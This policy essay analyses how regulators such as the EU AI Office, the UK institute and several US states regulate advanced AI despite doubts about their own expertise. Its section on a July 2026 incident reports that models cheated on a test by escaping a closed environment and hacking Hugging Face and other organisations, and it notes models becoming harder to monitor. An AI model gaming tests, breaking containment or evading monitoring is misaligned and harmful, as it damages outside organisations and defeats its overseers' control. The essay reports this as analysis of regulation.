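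At least 12 of the 27 member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, according to the news site Forkast. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement a year later, it was still reminding states that success would depend on authorities being "properly designated and adequately resourced".

The AI Office oversees general-purpose models and AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. National authorities oversee most other systems. If a European toymaker built a talking doll on another company's model, a national authority, possibly one with hardly any technical staff, would oversee it.

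In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to postpone its main requirements for high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as hiring and credit. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it cited missing technical standards and the late designation of national authorities. The New York Times, however, found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act. The Commission's explanation may be sincere, but postponing a rule until inspectors are ready also sounds better than postponing it because companies dislike it.

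The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could not compel companies to do anything. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the supervision in that period as "very cooperative" (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). However, the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, before the company agreed in June 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026).

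The AI Office's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain a model and test it, and require the company to reduce the risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini (2026)). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company just for refusing an information request. If the AI Office found that a model on sale in Europe could guide an amateur into a hospital's network, it could order the developer to fix the problem and punish it for refusing, while the British institute could do neither.

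The office first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions about how they handle the most serious risks. The requests were officially titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler writes that they were less simple than that suggests and that the office "has done its homework". His firm sells help with compliance, which gives him some reason to make the requests sound demanding, but he also speaks for the companies that have to answer them.

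### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two of its models, including its flagship, Sol, in a closed environment. To cheat on the test, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, reached the internet and hacked into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing.

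The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The AI Office could not have punished anyone at that point, however expert it was, because its enforcement powers had not yet taken effect.

The powers have since taken effect. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report, based on more than 20 interviews, that found two problems. First, it is unclear whether the Act covers the hack, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. Second, the technical know-how needed for enforcement is still being built. Hiring would help with the know-how but would not change the exemption.

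In October, lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covers models that escaped during testing (Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, so the companies can argue that the Act doesn't apply.

The Commission has at least three possible replies. First, the exemption ends when a model goes on sale, so it matters whether Europeans could already buy Sol when OpenAI tested it. Second, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which certainly include Hugging Face's live systems, though OpenAI could answer that it never meant to test anything there. Third, Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The Commission may be preparing a reply similar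 to the third, as people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

If the Commission takes that route, the office would again need technical expertise, because proving that OpenAI assessed the risk badly would mean showing what a competent company would have expected. The office would have to establish whether OpenAI should have foreseen that a model would find an unknown flaw and use it to cheat, and how strong the closed environment should have been. If it couldn't, it could lose the case even if its argument about Article 2 succeeded.

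A hypothetical example shows how the two problems combine. Suppose officials see a 50% chance that the courts will agree the Act applies and a 60% chance that the office can prove the risk assessment was inadequate. If the two are independent, the chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. Perfect expertise would raise it to 50%, and a law that clearly applied would raise it to 60%. If officials instead saw only a 10% chance that the courts would agree, they would put their chance of winning at 10% at most, even with complete confidence in their own staff. They might then drop the case, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that they doubted their expertise.

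The office's questions are some evidence of what it knows. In October the Commission asked both companies for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. In November it asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This last question is sharp because it concerns whether the companies would notice another breach, but asking it takes much less expertise than checking the answer.

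Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission had not announced any by 6 December. A spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Some people think the Commission has been too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. But in early December the office had held its powers for only four months, and losing a badly prepared case in court could weaken the Act for years. The pace therefore doesn't show whether officials doubt their expertise, doubt the law or are just being careful.

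### Expertise without powers and powers without much expertise

| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | £100 million at the start | $10 million a year | €46.5 million at the start |
| Access to models | If the company agrees | If the company agrees | Can demand it since 2 August 2026 |
| What it can do about a dangerous model | Tell the company and ministers | Tell the company, the Commerce Department and the White House | Order changes, with fines and market restrictions behind the order |
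| What mainly stands in the way of enforcement | No law on advanced models | An administration that does not want to regulate | Doubtful legal reach and a small staff |

The British institute has considerable expertise but no powers over companies, while the AI Office has strong powers but a safety unit of about 40 people. An agency's confidence in its technical expertise is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation.

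The evidence for this is indirect, because funding and staff numbers are crude measures of expertise and don't measure confidence in it. None of the three bodies has published an estimate of its own competence. The EU publicly insists that the Act is powerful enough to protect Europeans, according to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). But that claim is about the law rather than the EU's expertise, and governments rarely say publicly that their laws don't work.

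The AI Act is evidence that regulating AI doesn't depend on confidence in existing expertise. It requires member states to find staff who understand AI and sets up a panel of scientists to advise the enforcers. These provisions suggest that lawmakers passed the Act even though they thought the authorities didn't yet know enough, and left others to close the gap.

Britain provides weaker evidence than the United States that confidence in technical expertise isn't enough to produce regulation. Ministers have funded the institute generously, so they clearly value it, but they might trust its tests and still doubt that civil servants could turn them into a workable law. The American case doesn't have this problem, because Lutnick ruled out regulation without mentioning competence.

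Confidence could still affect how well a law works once it is passed. Many of the Act's most demanding duties for advanced models depend on what companies declare about themselves. In November three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in safety tests. Without that capacity, an official who suspects that a declaration is false must either accept it or accuse a company that knows far more than she does.

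## How self-doubt shapes the kind of rule

An agency that doubts its expertise can still regulate by choosing a rule that leaves the hardest technical work to someone else. It can state general principles, or require companies to disclose information or write their own safety plans. It can also adopt technical standards from outside bodies, license private firms to do the regulating, supervise small trials, or apply stricter rules to any model above a certain size. All of these make a rule easier to write, but most do much less to help the agency check whether companies comply.

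### Principles, disclosure, plans, standards and trials

General principles take the least expertise to write. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) reports that by 2019 researchers had counted 634 AI programmes that set expectations governments could not directly enforce. Most such documents are fairly abstract and recommend the same few things, such as fairness and transparency. An official who tells banks that their lending software must be fair does not have to define fairness. A bank could approve the same share of men and women, or it could demand the same chance of repayment from everyone, but it usually can't do both. An official who later investigates a disputed case has to pick a definition and test the software against it, which takes expertise.

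Disclosure rules are nearly as easy to write. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and to label deepfakes. An official can use a chatbot to check whether it identifies itself as AI, but finding an unlabelled deepfake takes technical tools, which sometimes fail.

Management-based regulation requires each company to work out what could go wrong in its own business, then write and follow a plan to prevent it. Food safety regulators, for example, have companies identify the points where pathogens could contaminate their food and decide what to do about each. The law professor Cary Coglianese, interviewed for PYMNTS's *Regulators Look to New Tools, Tactics to Keep Pace with Innovation*, likes the method's flexibility and points out that the regulator doesn't have to work out every precaution itself. He also thinks it needs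 legal liability behind it and capable people in the agency. Hadfield and Clark find that almost all Western regulation of AI takes this form. Food is an easier case, though, because inspectors know roughly what temperature kills salmonella and can recognise a bad plan, while nobody has equally reliable knowledge about the most advanced AI models.

With a good technical standard, an inspector doesn't have to judge a plan. Under Canada's toy rules, a doll fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. An inspector can check that with a ruler and a stopwatch. Hadfield and Clark argue that for AI, standards bodies have mostly produced procedures rather than tests like this. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires a company to set objectives such as fairness,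 but the company decides what they mean. An agency that adopts this standard because it can't define fairness therefore lets the companies it regulates define it.

Hadfield and Clark also object that standards committees consist mainly of industry engineers, who are not accountable to voters. That mattered little when such bodies wrote safety standards for steam boilers, because everyone agreed that explosions should be prevented, but people disagree much more about what counts as discrimination.

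In a supervised trial, often called a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product on a small scale while the regulator watches. Suppose 200 families in the invented toy agency's trial use the talking doll for 30 days and have 20 conversations a day, which makes 120,000 conversations. If none is harmful, the rule of thumb from the earlier example puts the true rate at 0.0025% or less. At that rate, 100,000 dolls could still have up to 50 harmful conversations a day, compared with up to 3,000 based on the company's own 2,000 tests. The real assurance is weaker, because the same 200 children have all the conversations. Someone at the agency also has to recognise a harmful conversation among 120,000. But the staff learn how the product behaves before they write a rule, which mostly doesn't happen with the other options.

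### The talking doll under three kinds of rule

Suppose the toy agency wants to stop dolls from asking children to keep secrets from their parents. It could require a safety plan, adopt an outside technical standard or license private regulators.

In a safety plan, a toymaker might promise to block phrases such as "don't tell your mum", hold 2,000 test conversations before every update and review complaints each week. A clerk with no technical training can check that the plan exists and that the dated test records match the updates, but probably won't notice that the filter misses "this is just for us". To find such gaps, someone at the agency has to think of other wordings and try them. If the law requires only that the company follow its plan, the company can comply even if the plan is bad.

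Under a technical standard, a laboratory asks the doll a fixed set of questions and the agency checks the score. China has such a standard for chatbots. Developers must keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The toy agency could run such a test without understanding how the doll works, but it would have to judge whether 95% is good enough, since a doll could pass while answering one in 20 of the questions it should refuse. It would also have to notice when the test questions no longer resembled what children say to dolls.

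Under the third kind of rule, the toymaker has to hire one of several licensed private regulators, and the agency sets the result that each regulator must achieve, such as no more than five confirmed complaints a year for every 10,000 dolls. If the dolls overseen by one regulator produce three complaints per 10,000 and those overseen by another produce nine, the agency has to work out why. The second regulator may be lax, or its dolls may be for older children, who are better at telling their parents what happened. Finding out takes statistical expertise more than AI engineering. But if children do keep the secrets, both figures are too low, and the agency needs some other way to find out what the dolls are saying.

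### The EU code of practice

The European Union mostly chose safety plans for the most advanced models. A 2025 code of practice explains how companies should carry out the AI Act's duties for these models, which include testing them and tracking serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but until formal standards are ready, companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Early signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

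Independent experts drafted the code during a consultation that the AI Office led over many months. Companies, industry groups, academics and civil society organisations took part. The office therefore did not need the expertise to write the code alone, but the companies that would have to follow it had a chance to shape it.

The code requires each company to describe in a safety framework how it manages risk. For example, a company has to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these duties and offers a detailed checklist for allocating the responsibilities. An official could probably check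 the allocation with the company's organisation chart and a few interviews. Deciding whether the risk team has enough computing power is harder, because the official would have to know what a thorough test of the model requires.

The AI Office also has to judge how companies test their models. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the code specifies the steps at which companies must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant. Her example is GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model trained to refuse dangerous requests. A model that refuses a dangerous task in a test might be unable to do it or just unwilling. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which assumes the model could have done the task.

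How a company counts refusals can change its score a great deal. Suppose a model gets 100 dangerous tasks, completes 20, fails at 30 and refuses 50. A company that counts refusals as successes reports 70%, while one that counts them as failures reports 20%. An official who compared the two reports without noticing the different counting methods would think the company with the more cautious method had the more dangerous model.

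Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards for a technology that changes so fast. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which companies make judgements, so that every company has to explain its choices in a comparable way. This would suit an office that doubts its expertise, because it would need to know where the choices arise but not which choice is right.

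Even with the list, the office would still have to make the hardest decisions. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor and released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's training to behave well. To decide whether that was acceptable, the office has to answer the technical question of how reliable such training is and the non-technical question of how much risk Europeans should bear.

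### Computing power as a trigger

A numerical trigger determines which models or companies a rule covers. The AI Act's figure is 10^25 training operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the US government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were biological sequences. Officials need little expertise to apply such a number if companies report honestly, but they need much more to choose it and keep it up to date.

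Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why regulators fall back on model size. The same general-purpose model can write children's stories, draft legal documents and screen job applicants. These uses carry different risks and have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size. Size is easy to define and measure but often a poor guide to harm, so Wang, Selbst and colleagues would rather regulate uses. Governor Newsom gave a similar reason for vetoing California's 2024 safety bill. He said it applied strict standards based on size without adequately considering whether companies used the models in risky settings (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

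A numerical threshold also goes out of date, and it can become too low and too high at once. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects that as the technology advances, today's threshold will come to cover small firms that lack the means to comply. He also notes that many thresholds would have excluded the first reasoning models, which owed much of their ability to further training after the main run. He put gains in algorithmic efficiency at around 400% a year. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by three quarters each year, a model that needed 10^25 operations would need only about 6 × 10^23 two years later. The AI Act's threshold would then exclude a model as capable as those it was meant to cover.

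Ball would regulate companies instead of models. Illinois's new law does this in part by covering large developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Looking up revenue in a company's accounts takes even less expertise than counting a model's training operations, but a revenue threshold would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

The AI Act's training-compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model is highly capable, so a company can argue that its large model isn't. The AI Office then has to assess the model's capabilities, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

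### China's filing rules

A regulator that knows too little can require companies to report to it before it writes more specific rules. China's 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see on apps and websites, created a registry where companies had to file the type of algorithm, details of how it worked and an assessment of its safety. Citing research by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Hadfield and Clark attribute the registry partly to regulators' lack of visibility into how companies' systems worked.

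The authorities used the same registry twice more, for AI-generated media and for chatbots. The rules also became more precise. A 2023 regulation required chatbot providers to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid discrimination, and a technical standard then turned such duties into the test questions and pass marks described above.

This order of events suggests that officials learned from the filings, but they could have learned the same things from the companies' engineers or from chatbots already on the market. Communist Party organisations inside Chinese companies also give the state a direct view of the companies' work, which Western regulators don't have. China was also already setting rules while it collected information. The 2021 regulation let users turn off personalised recommendations and banned some forms of price discrimination.

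Biden's reporting rule might have taught American officials something similar, but President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, 15 months after Biden signed it. A registry is useful to an inexperienced agency only if it lasts long enough to compare filings from year to year.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark make the most ambitious case for delegation. They think governments lack the technical knowledge to regulate AI directly, but that if industry settles the technical details, people whom voters can't remove will be making political choices. They propose regulatory markets, in which a government decides what result it wants and requires AI companies to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator. These regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and lose their licences if they fail to achieve the result.

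The market is meant to attract investment. Companies spend billions on making AI more capable and very little on tools for controlling it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that hiring more engineers into government would change this, because governments are bad at taking the financial risks that new technology requires. A private regulator could raise money from investors to build, for example, software that constantly checks a bank's AI for signs of fraud. It could also sell the same service in several countries, each of which would set its own targets.

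Clark and Hadfield both had ties to companies that such a scheme would regulate. Clark was OpenAI's policy director when the first version of the proposal appeared in 2019, and he later co-founded Anthropic. Hadfield advised OpenAI on policy. They revised the paper in 2023 and again for a law journal in 2026. These companies would have had some reason to prefer regulators they could choose, although they would also have had to pay them.

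Ball's 2025 version is voluntary. Developers that opt in are protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored California's new law on independent verification.

That law, SB 813, is weaker than either proposal. It requires a state agency to develop criteria for approving private verifiers by January 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but AI companies don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit, a completed audit counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so it will rely on expertise from firms that the verifiers may later examine.

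One objection to private AI regulators is that a government unable to judge AI may also be unable to judge them. Hadfield and Clark accept much of this. They write that governments would still need more technical experts of their own, though perhaps fewer than if they regulated directly, since they might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

The objection is weaker when the government can count the results. For instance, it can compare the accident rates of self-driving cars under different private regulators without understanding the cars' software. Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example is much harder. They want private firms to test whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon, and a government expert group to decide whether the tests justify "high confidence" that the models couldn't. The group would need most of the expertise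 the government was trying to do without.

The government also could not wait for results to judge a private regulator. A lax one that allowed a catastrophe every 50 years on average would still have about an 82% chance of going ten years without one.

Competition between private regulators could make matters worse. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recounts that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get a top rating for its securities from one agency could go to another. Hadfield and Clark want companies to be able to switch private regulators because switching rewards better methods, but it also rewards leniency unless the government can tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one. This market is therefore likely to work worst for the governments most tempted to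 delegate because they doubt their own expertise.

Kalkar and colleagues would have a separate body collect fees from AI companies and assign their evaluators, so that companies couldn't choose their own. California lets a company pay its verifier if the payment doesn't depend on the result, but a verifier that finds too many faults may not get hired again. Private evaluators already depend on AI companies. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models had carried out.

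A government can test a private regulator without matching its expertise. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from forensic science, where examiners sometimes receive test samples mixed in with real cases, without knowing which are which. An agency could similarly add a model with a known flaw to a verifier's workload and check whether the verifier finds it. Planting the flaw would take a few experts, but far fewer than examining every model on the market. However, no institution currently certifies AI evaluators, and many of the few qualified people work for the AI companies.

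### Self-doubt or political convenience

Hadfield and Clark think governments know they lack technical detail and hope standards bodies will supply it. On this account, self-doubt explains the form of the rules. But rules of this form also suit companies, and governments that want to appear active without upsetting industry. In 2019, when most AI governance still consisted of voluntary principles, Google described self-regulation and co-regulation as largely successful.

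In California, the two explanations are hard to separate. Lawmakers dropped requirements for outside audits from at least four AI bills, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee thought the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who was qualified to carry out audits or what standards auditors should apply. Trade groups including the state Chamber of Commerce had said much the same, calling the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". When an early version of SB 813 then proposed a seven-member commission to write the standards, the Chamber objected that no seven people could have enough expertise.

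The Chamber's two positions are consistent, since it prefers standards organisations that can draw on thousands of experts. But together they would have left California without audits for years, which many of the Chamber's members would presumably have liked. The final law has no commission. Opponents are on record doubting the regulator's expertise, but nothing shows that officials shared that doubt. When Sen. McNerney's office announced the signing of his bill, it claimed that California was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

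Illinois faced the same shortage of auditors, but a law it enacted in July 2026 requires large developers to undergo an outside audit every year from 2028. The late start may reflect doubt about whether enough auditors exist yet. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, which doesn't designate a body to approve the auditors. California will approve verifiers but doesn't require anyone to use them. A lack of expertise can't explain why only Illinois made audits compulsory.

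If self-doubt determines the kind of rule officials choose, their rules should become more specific as they learn. China's did, but the Party's wish to control what chatbots say would also lead to more specific rules. American federal policy went the other way, from compulsory reporting in 2023 to a voluntary accord in 2026, while government specialists gained experience testing advanced models. Politics explains this shift much better than self-doubt does.

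Another clue to why a government delegates oversight is whether it also pays for the experts it needs to supervise those it delegates to. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft bill under which the federal testing centre would license private verifiers to audit advanced models twice a year. Obernolte thinks the centre needs far more money. If Congress gave it the job without the money, political convenience would be a likelier explanation for the delegation than self-doubt.

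## How the example of other jurisdictions lowers the risk of acting

An agency that can't judge a rule for itself may find that a peer jurisdiction, meaning a country, state or bloc it treats as comparable to its own, has already adopted one. Policy diffusion occurs when a policy spreads because one government's choice changes another's. New York's law on advanced AI models, for example, follows California's closely.

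### What a peer's rule provides

In the earlier worked example, leaders who thought their staff were right only 60% of the time saw a 50% chance that a rule on AI-generated ads was necessary, and they rejected it because its expected value was −1. Suppose a peer studies the problem independently and adopts the same rule, and the leaders think the peer also gets such questions right 60% of the time. The chance that the rule is necessary and the peer adopts it is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The chance that it is unnecessary and the peer adopts it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The leaders' estimate that the rule is necessary therefore rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%. The rule's expected value becomes 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 − 1 = +1, so they adopt it.

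The peer's example changes the decision only because these leaders doubt their staff. Leaders who thought the staff were right 80% of the time would have adopted the rule without it. If the staff had advised against the rule, those leaders would have put the chance that it was necessary at 14%, and the peer's example would have raised that only to 20%. So an agency that doubts its own staff is easier for other governments to influence.

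If the peer copied a third government, it would have adopted the rule whether or not the rule was necessary, so the leaders learn nothing and their estimate should stay at 50%. Usually they can't be sure whether the peer did its own work. If they see an even chance that it copied, their estimate rises only to 53%, and the rule's expected value is still slightly negative. They should adopt the rule only if they put the chance of copying below a third. A peer that relied on the same expert report as the agency's own staff adds no evidence either, because the leaders would be counting the same report twice.

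A long list of adopters can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose another agency's staff, also right 60% of the time, advise against the rule, which leaves its leaders 31% confident in it. One independent peer's adoption raises that to 40%, a second to 50% and a third to 60%. After the third, they adopt the rule against their staff's advice. They would also have adopted it if their staff had been in favour, so the next government learns nothing from their decision. Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) note in *Policy Diffusion* that later adopters are more likely to be emulating others, which means adopting a policy because it has come to seem proper.

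If a peer studied the rule and rejected it, that evidence would also change the first agency's estimate, lowering it from 50% to 40%. But a decision not to regulate usually attracts less notice than a new law, so leaders may count the peers that adopted the rule and miss those that rejected it.

A peer's rule also gives the agency text to copy, which can help even if the peer knew very little. If copying halves the enactment cost from 1 to 0.5, the leaders need to be 52.5% sure to act instead of 55%. The difference is small here, but it could matter a lot to an agency that understands the problem and doubts it can write a workable rule.

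It also gives leaders some protection from blame. In the earlier example, leaders who expected to lose 10 units through blame for an unnecessary rule had to be 70% sure before acting. If pointing to a respected government that made the same mistake halves the blame, they need to be 64% sure. If it removes the blame, they need to be only 55% sure.

Finally, the agency has less reason to fear that companies will leave. Suppose the leaders at 60% expect the rule to drive some firms into a neighbouring state, a loss of 2 units that lowers the rule's value from +1 to −1. If the neighbour adopts the same rule, firms gain nothing by moving there, and the loss disappears.

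| What the peer provides | What changes for the agency | Whether it still works if the peer copied someone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Its estimate of whether the rule is necessary | No |
| Text | The cost and difficulty of writing the rule | Yes |
| Cover | The blame it expects if the rule goes wrong | Yes |
| Less fear that firms will leave | The business it expects to lose | Yes, if firms expect the peer to enforce its rule |

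### Evidence that governments learn from one another

Governments that adopt similar rules within a few years of each other may be reacting to the same events. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a model in which governments choose between policies without knowing how well they work. In one version each government learns only from its own experience, and in the other they also learn from one another's. The two versions produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence that policies spread between governments could have come from governments acting independently.

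The versions also differ in ways that researchers can test. A government that learns only from itself won't care how a policy turned out elsewhere. A cluster of adoptions is therefore weak evidence that governments learn from each other. It is much better evidence if successful policies spread and failed ones don't. An earlier study by Volden found that American states were more likely to copy children's health insurance programmes that had reduced the share of poor children without insurance. Governments with moderate views should respond most to results, because in the model those with extreme views adopt or refuse a policy however well it works.

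In *Who Learns from What in Policy Diffusion Processes?*, Gilardi studied cuts in unemployment benefits across 18 OECD countries. He paired each country with each of the others and recorded whether one cut benefits after the other had done so, which gave him 3,332 cases in which imitation was possible. He then checked whether imitation was more likely if unemployment had fallen in the country that cut first, or if its governing party had done well at the next election.

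On average, neither result made governments more likely to follow. But governments run entirely by left-wing parties were about 7 percentage points more likely to follow when unemployment had fallen in the other country. Governments run entirely by right-wing parties were about 4 points more likely to follow when the party that made the cuts had done well with voters. The right-wing governments presumably already believed that cuts reduce unemployment, and wanted to know whether they could make cuts and still be re-elected.

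Gilardi could observe that one country did what another had already done, but not whether it was imitating. He also had to infer each government's beliefs from its ideology. His result still helps explain why earlier studies found so little evidence of learning, since they mostly assumed that every government learns the same thing from the same example.

Evidence about elections also arrives sooner than evidence about whether a policy works, and it can lead other governments to copy a policy that solves no problem. Gilardi and Wasserfallen give the example of the burqa ban in the Swiss canton of Ticino, where almost the only people who wore burqas were rich tourists. After 65.4% of voters approved the ban, politicians elsewhere in Switzerland quickly proposed the same ban because they had learned it was popular.

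The political news has been more mixed for AI laws. Technology lobbying groups that had resisted New York's bill promised more pressure on lawmakers who regulate AI, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A governor in another state can learn within one election how much that pressure hurts politically, but may need many years to learn whether the law prevented a disaster.

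Learning from a peer also takes expertise. Gilardi and Wasserfallen note that governments with more resources are better at using other governments' policies. An agency with few specialists can copy a rule without being able to tell whether it worked or why, so the AI regulators that most need a peer's evidence may be the least able to use it. Medicines regulators sometimes rely on one another's assessments, but they have trained reviewers to read them.

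### The temptation to wait

An agency that can learn from other governments' experiments may prefer to let them go first. In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2013) modelled two districts that can each pay to try out a policy and then adopt whichever version succeeded. Suppose a trial costs 0.3 and has a 50% chance of producing a policy worth 1. A district on its own would run the trial, because it expects to gain 0.2. If an identical neighbour is already running one, the district's own trial helps it only if that trial succeeds and the neighbour's fails. The chance of that is 25%, so the trial is worth 0.25, less than its cost, and the district waits. Two trials would have given the districts a combined net gain of 0.9, compared with 0.7 from one.

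A district that doubts its own ability is more tempted to wait. If it puts its chance of success at 40%, it values a second trial at 0.2, so it would wait even if the trial cost slightly less.

Callander and Harstad found that, to stop their neighbours from freeloading, districts wastefully choose policies that suit those neighbours less, even if it means giving up some of what they want themselves. A central government that will later impose one district's policy on everyone can counteract this, because each district then wants its own policy to be chosen. Callander and Harstad compare this competition to a tournament.

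Waiting is hard to detect, because a waiting government looks the same as one that has decided against a rule for its own reasons. In 2024, British ministers promised binding rules for the most advanced AI models, but they have not passed any. They could be waiting to see how the EU's law works, but the economic worries described earlier would explain the delay just as well.

### California's two bills

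California allows a rough before-and-after comparison because the same governor decided two bills on the same subject a year apart. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them.

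Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to size as the trigger and argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. He complained that no proper analysis of how AI systems were developing had informed the bill, but he didn't write that California lacked the expertise to regulate AI. He mentioned that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days, and he accepted that California might have to act alone, especially if Congress did nothing. He suggested getting better evidence from risk analyses by state agencies and from the US AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks.

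Newsom therefore wanted evidence, and was willing to take some of it from another government. He also asked for an expert report, which appeared in 2025 and recommended policies that generate evidence. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not create a Board of Frontier Models or require developers to be able to turn their models off.

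The report may have changed Newsom's mind, but the bill had changed as well. In the worked example, leaders who see a 50% chance that a rule is necessary reject one that does 10 units of good if it is necessary and 10 units of harm if not. A milder rule that does 5 units of good or 2 of harm, with the same enactment cost of 1, has a value of 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 − 1 = +0.5, so they adopt it even though their estimate hasn't changed. Separating the two effects would have required sending Newsom the old bill after the report, or the new bill without it.

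The report probably influenced what went into the law, since incident reports are a good way to generate evidence. It may also have made it easier for Newsom to sign the bill after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, because experts had told him what a sensible one looks like.

Congress had still not acted, and Newsom thought this strengthened the case for a state acting alone. He also had less reason to expect help from Washington, since the Trump administration had directed the institute he cited to guard against burdensome foreign regulation.

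Precedent seems to have mattered less. No other state had enacted such a law, but several of the largest developers had already signed the EU's code of practice, which requires a safety framework. A company that writes a framework for the EU spends little more to publish one for California. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted that EU rules would make similar rules elsewhere cheaper for companies in this way. Whether Newsom considered this is unknown, and his veto letter does not mention the EU.

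### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act looks like a clear case of diffusion, but the order of events complicates it.

| Date | Step | What other governments could offer at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act | No state law on advanced models to copy |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | EU rules about two months old, which the AI Office could not yet enforce |
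| 19 December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul approves the RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amends it | California's text, but no results |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the amendments | California's text and less than three months of results |
| 6 July 2026 | Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois's law | Text from two states and six months of results from one |

New York's RAISE Act was signed after California's SB 53, but its legislature had passed the bill more than three months before Newsom signed his, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The decision to legislate therefore can't have come from SB 53. Inferring from the signature dates that New York followed California would be the kind of mistake that Volden and colleagues warn about. The two legislatures had probably been following the same national debate.

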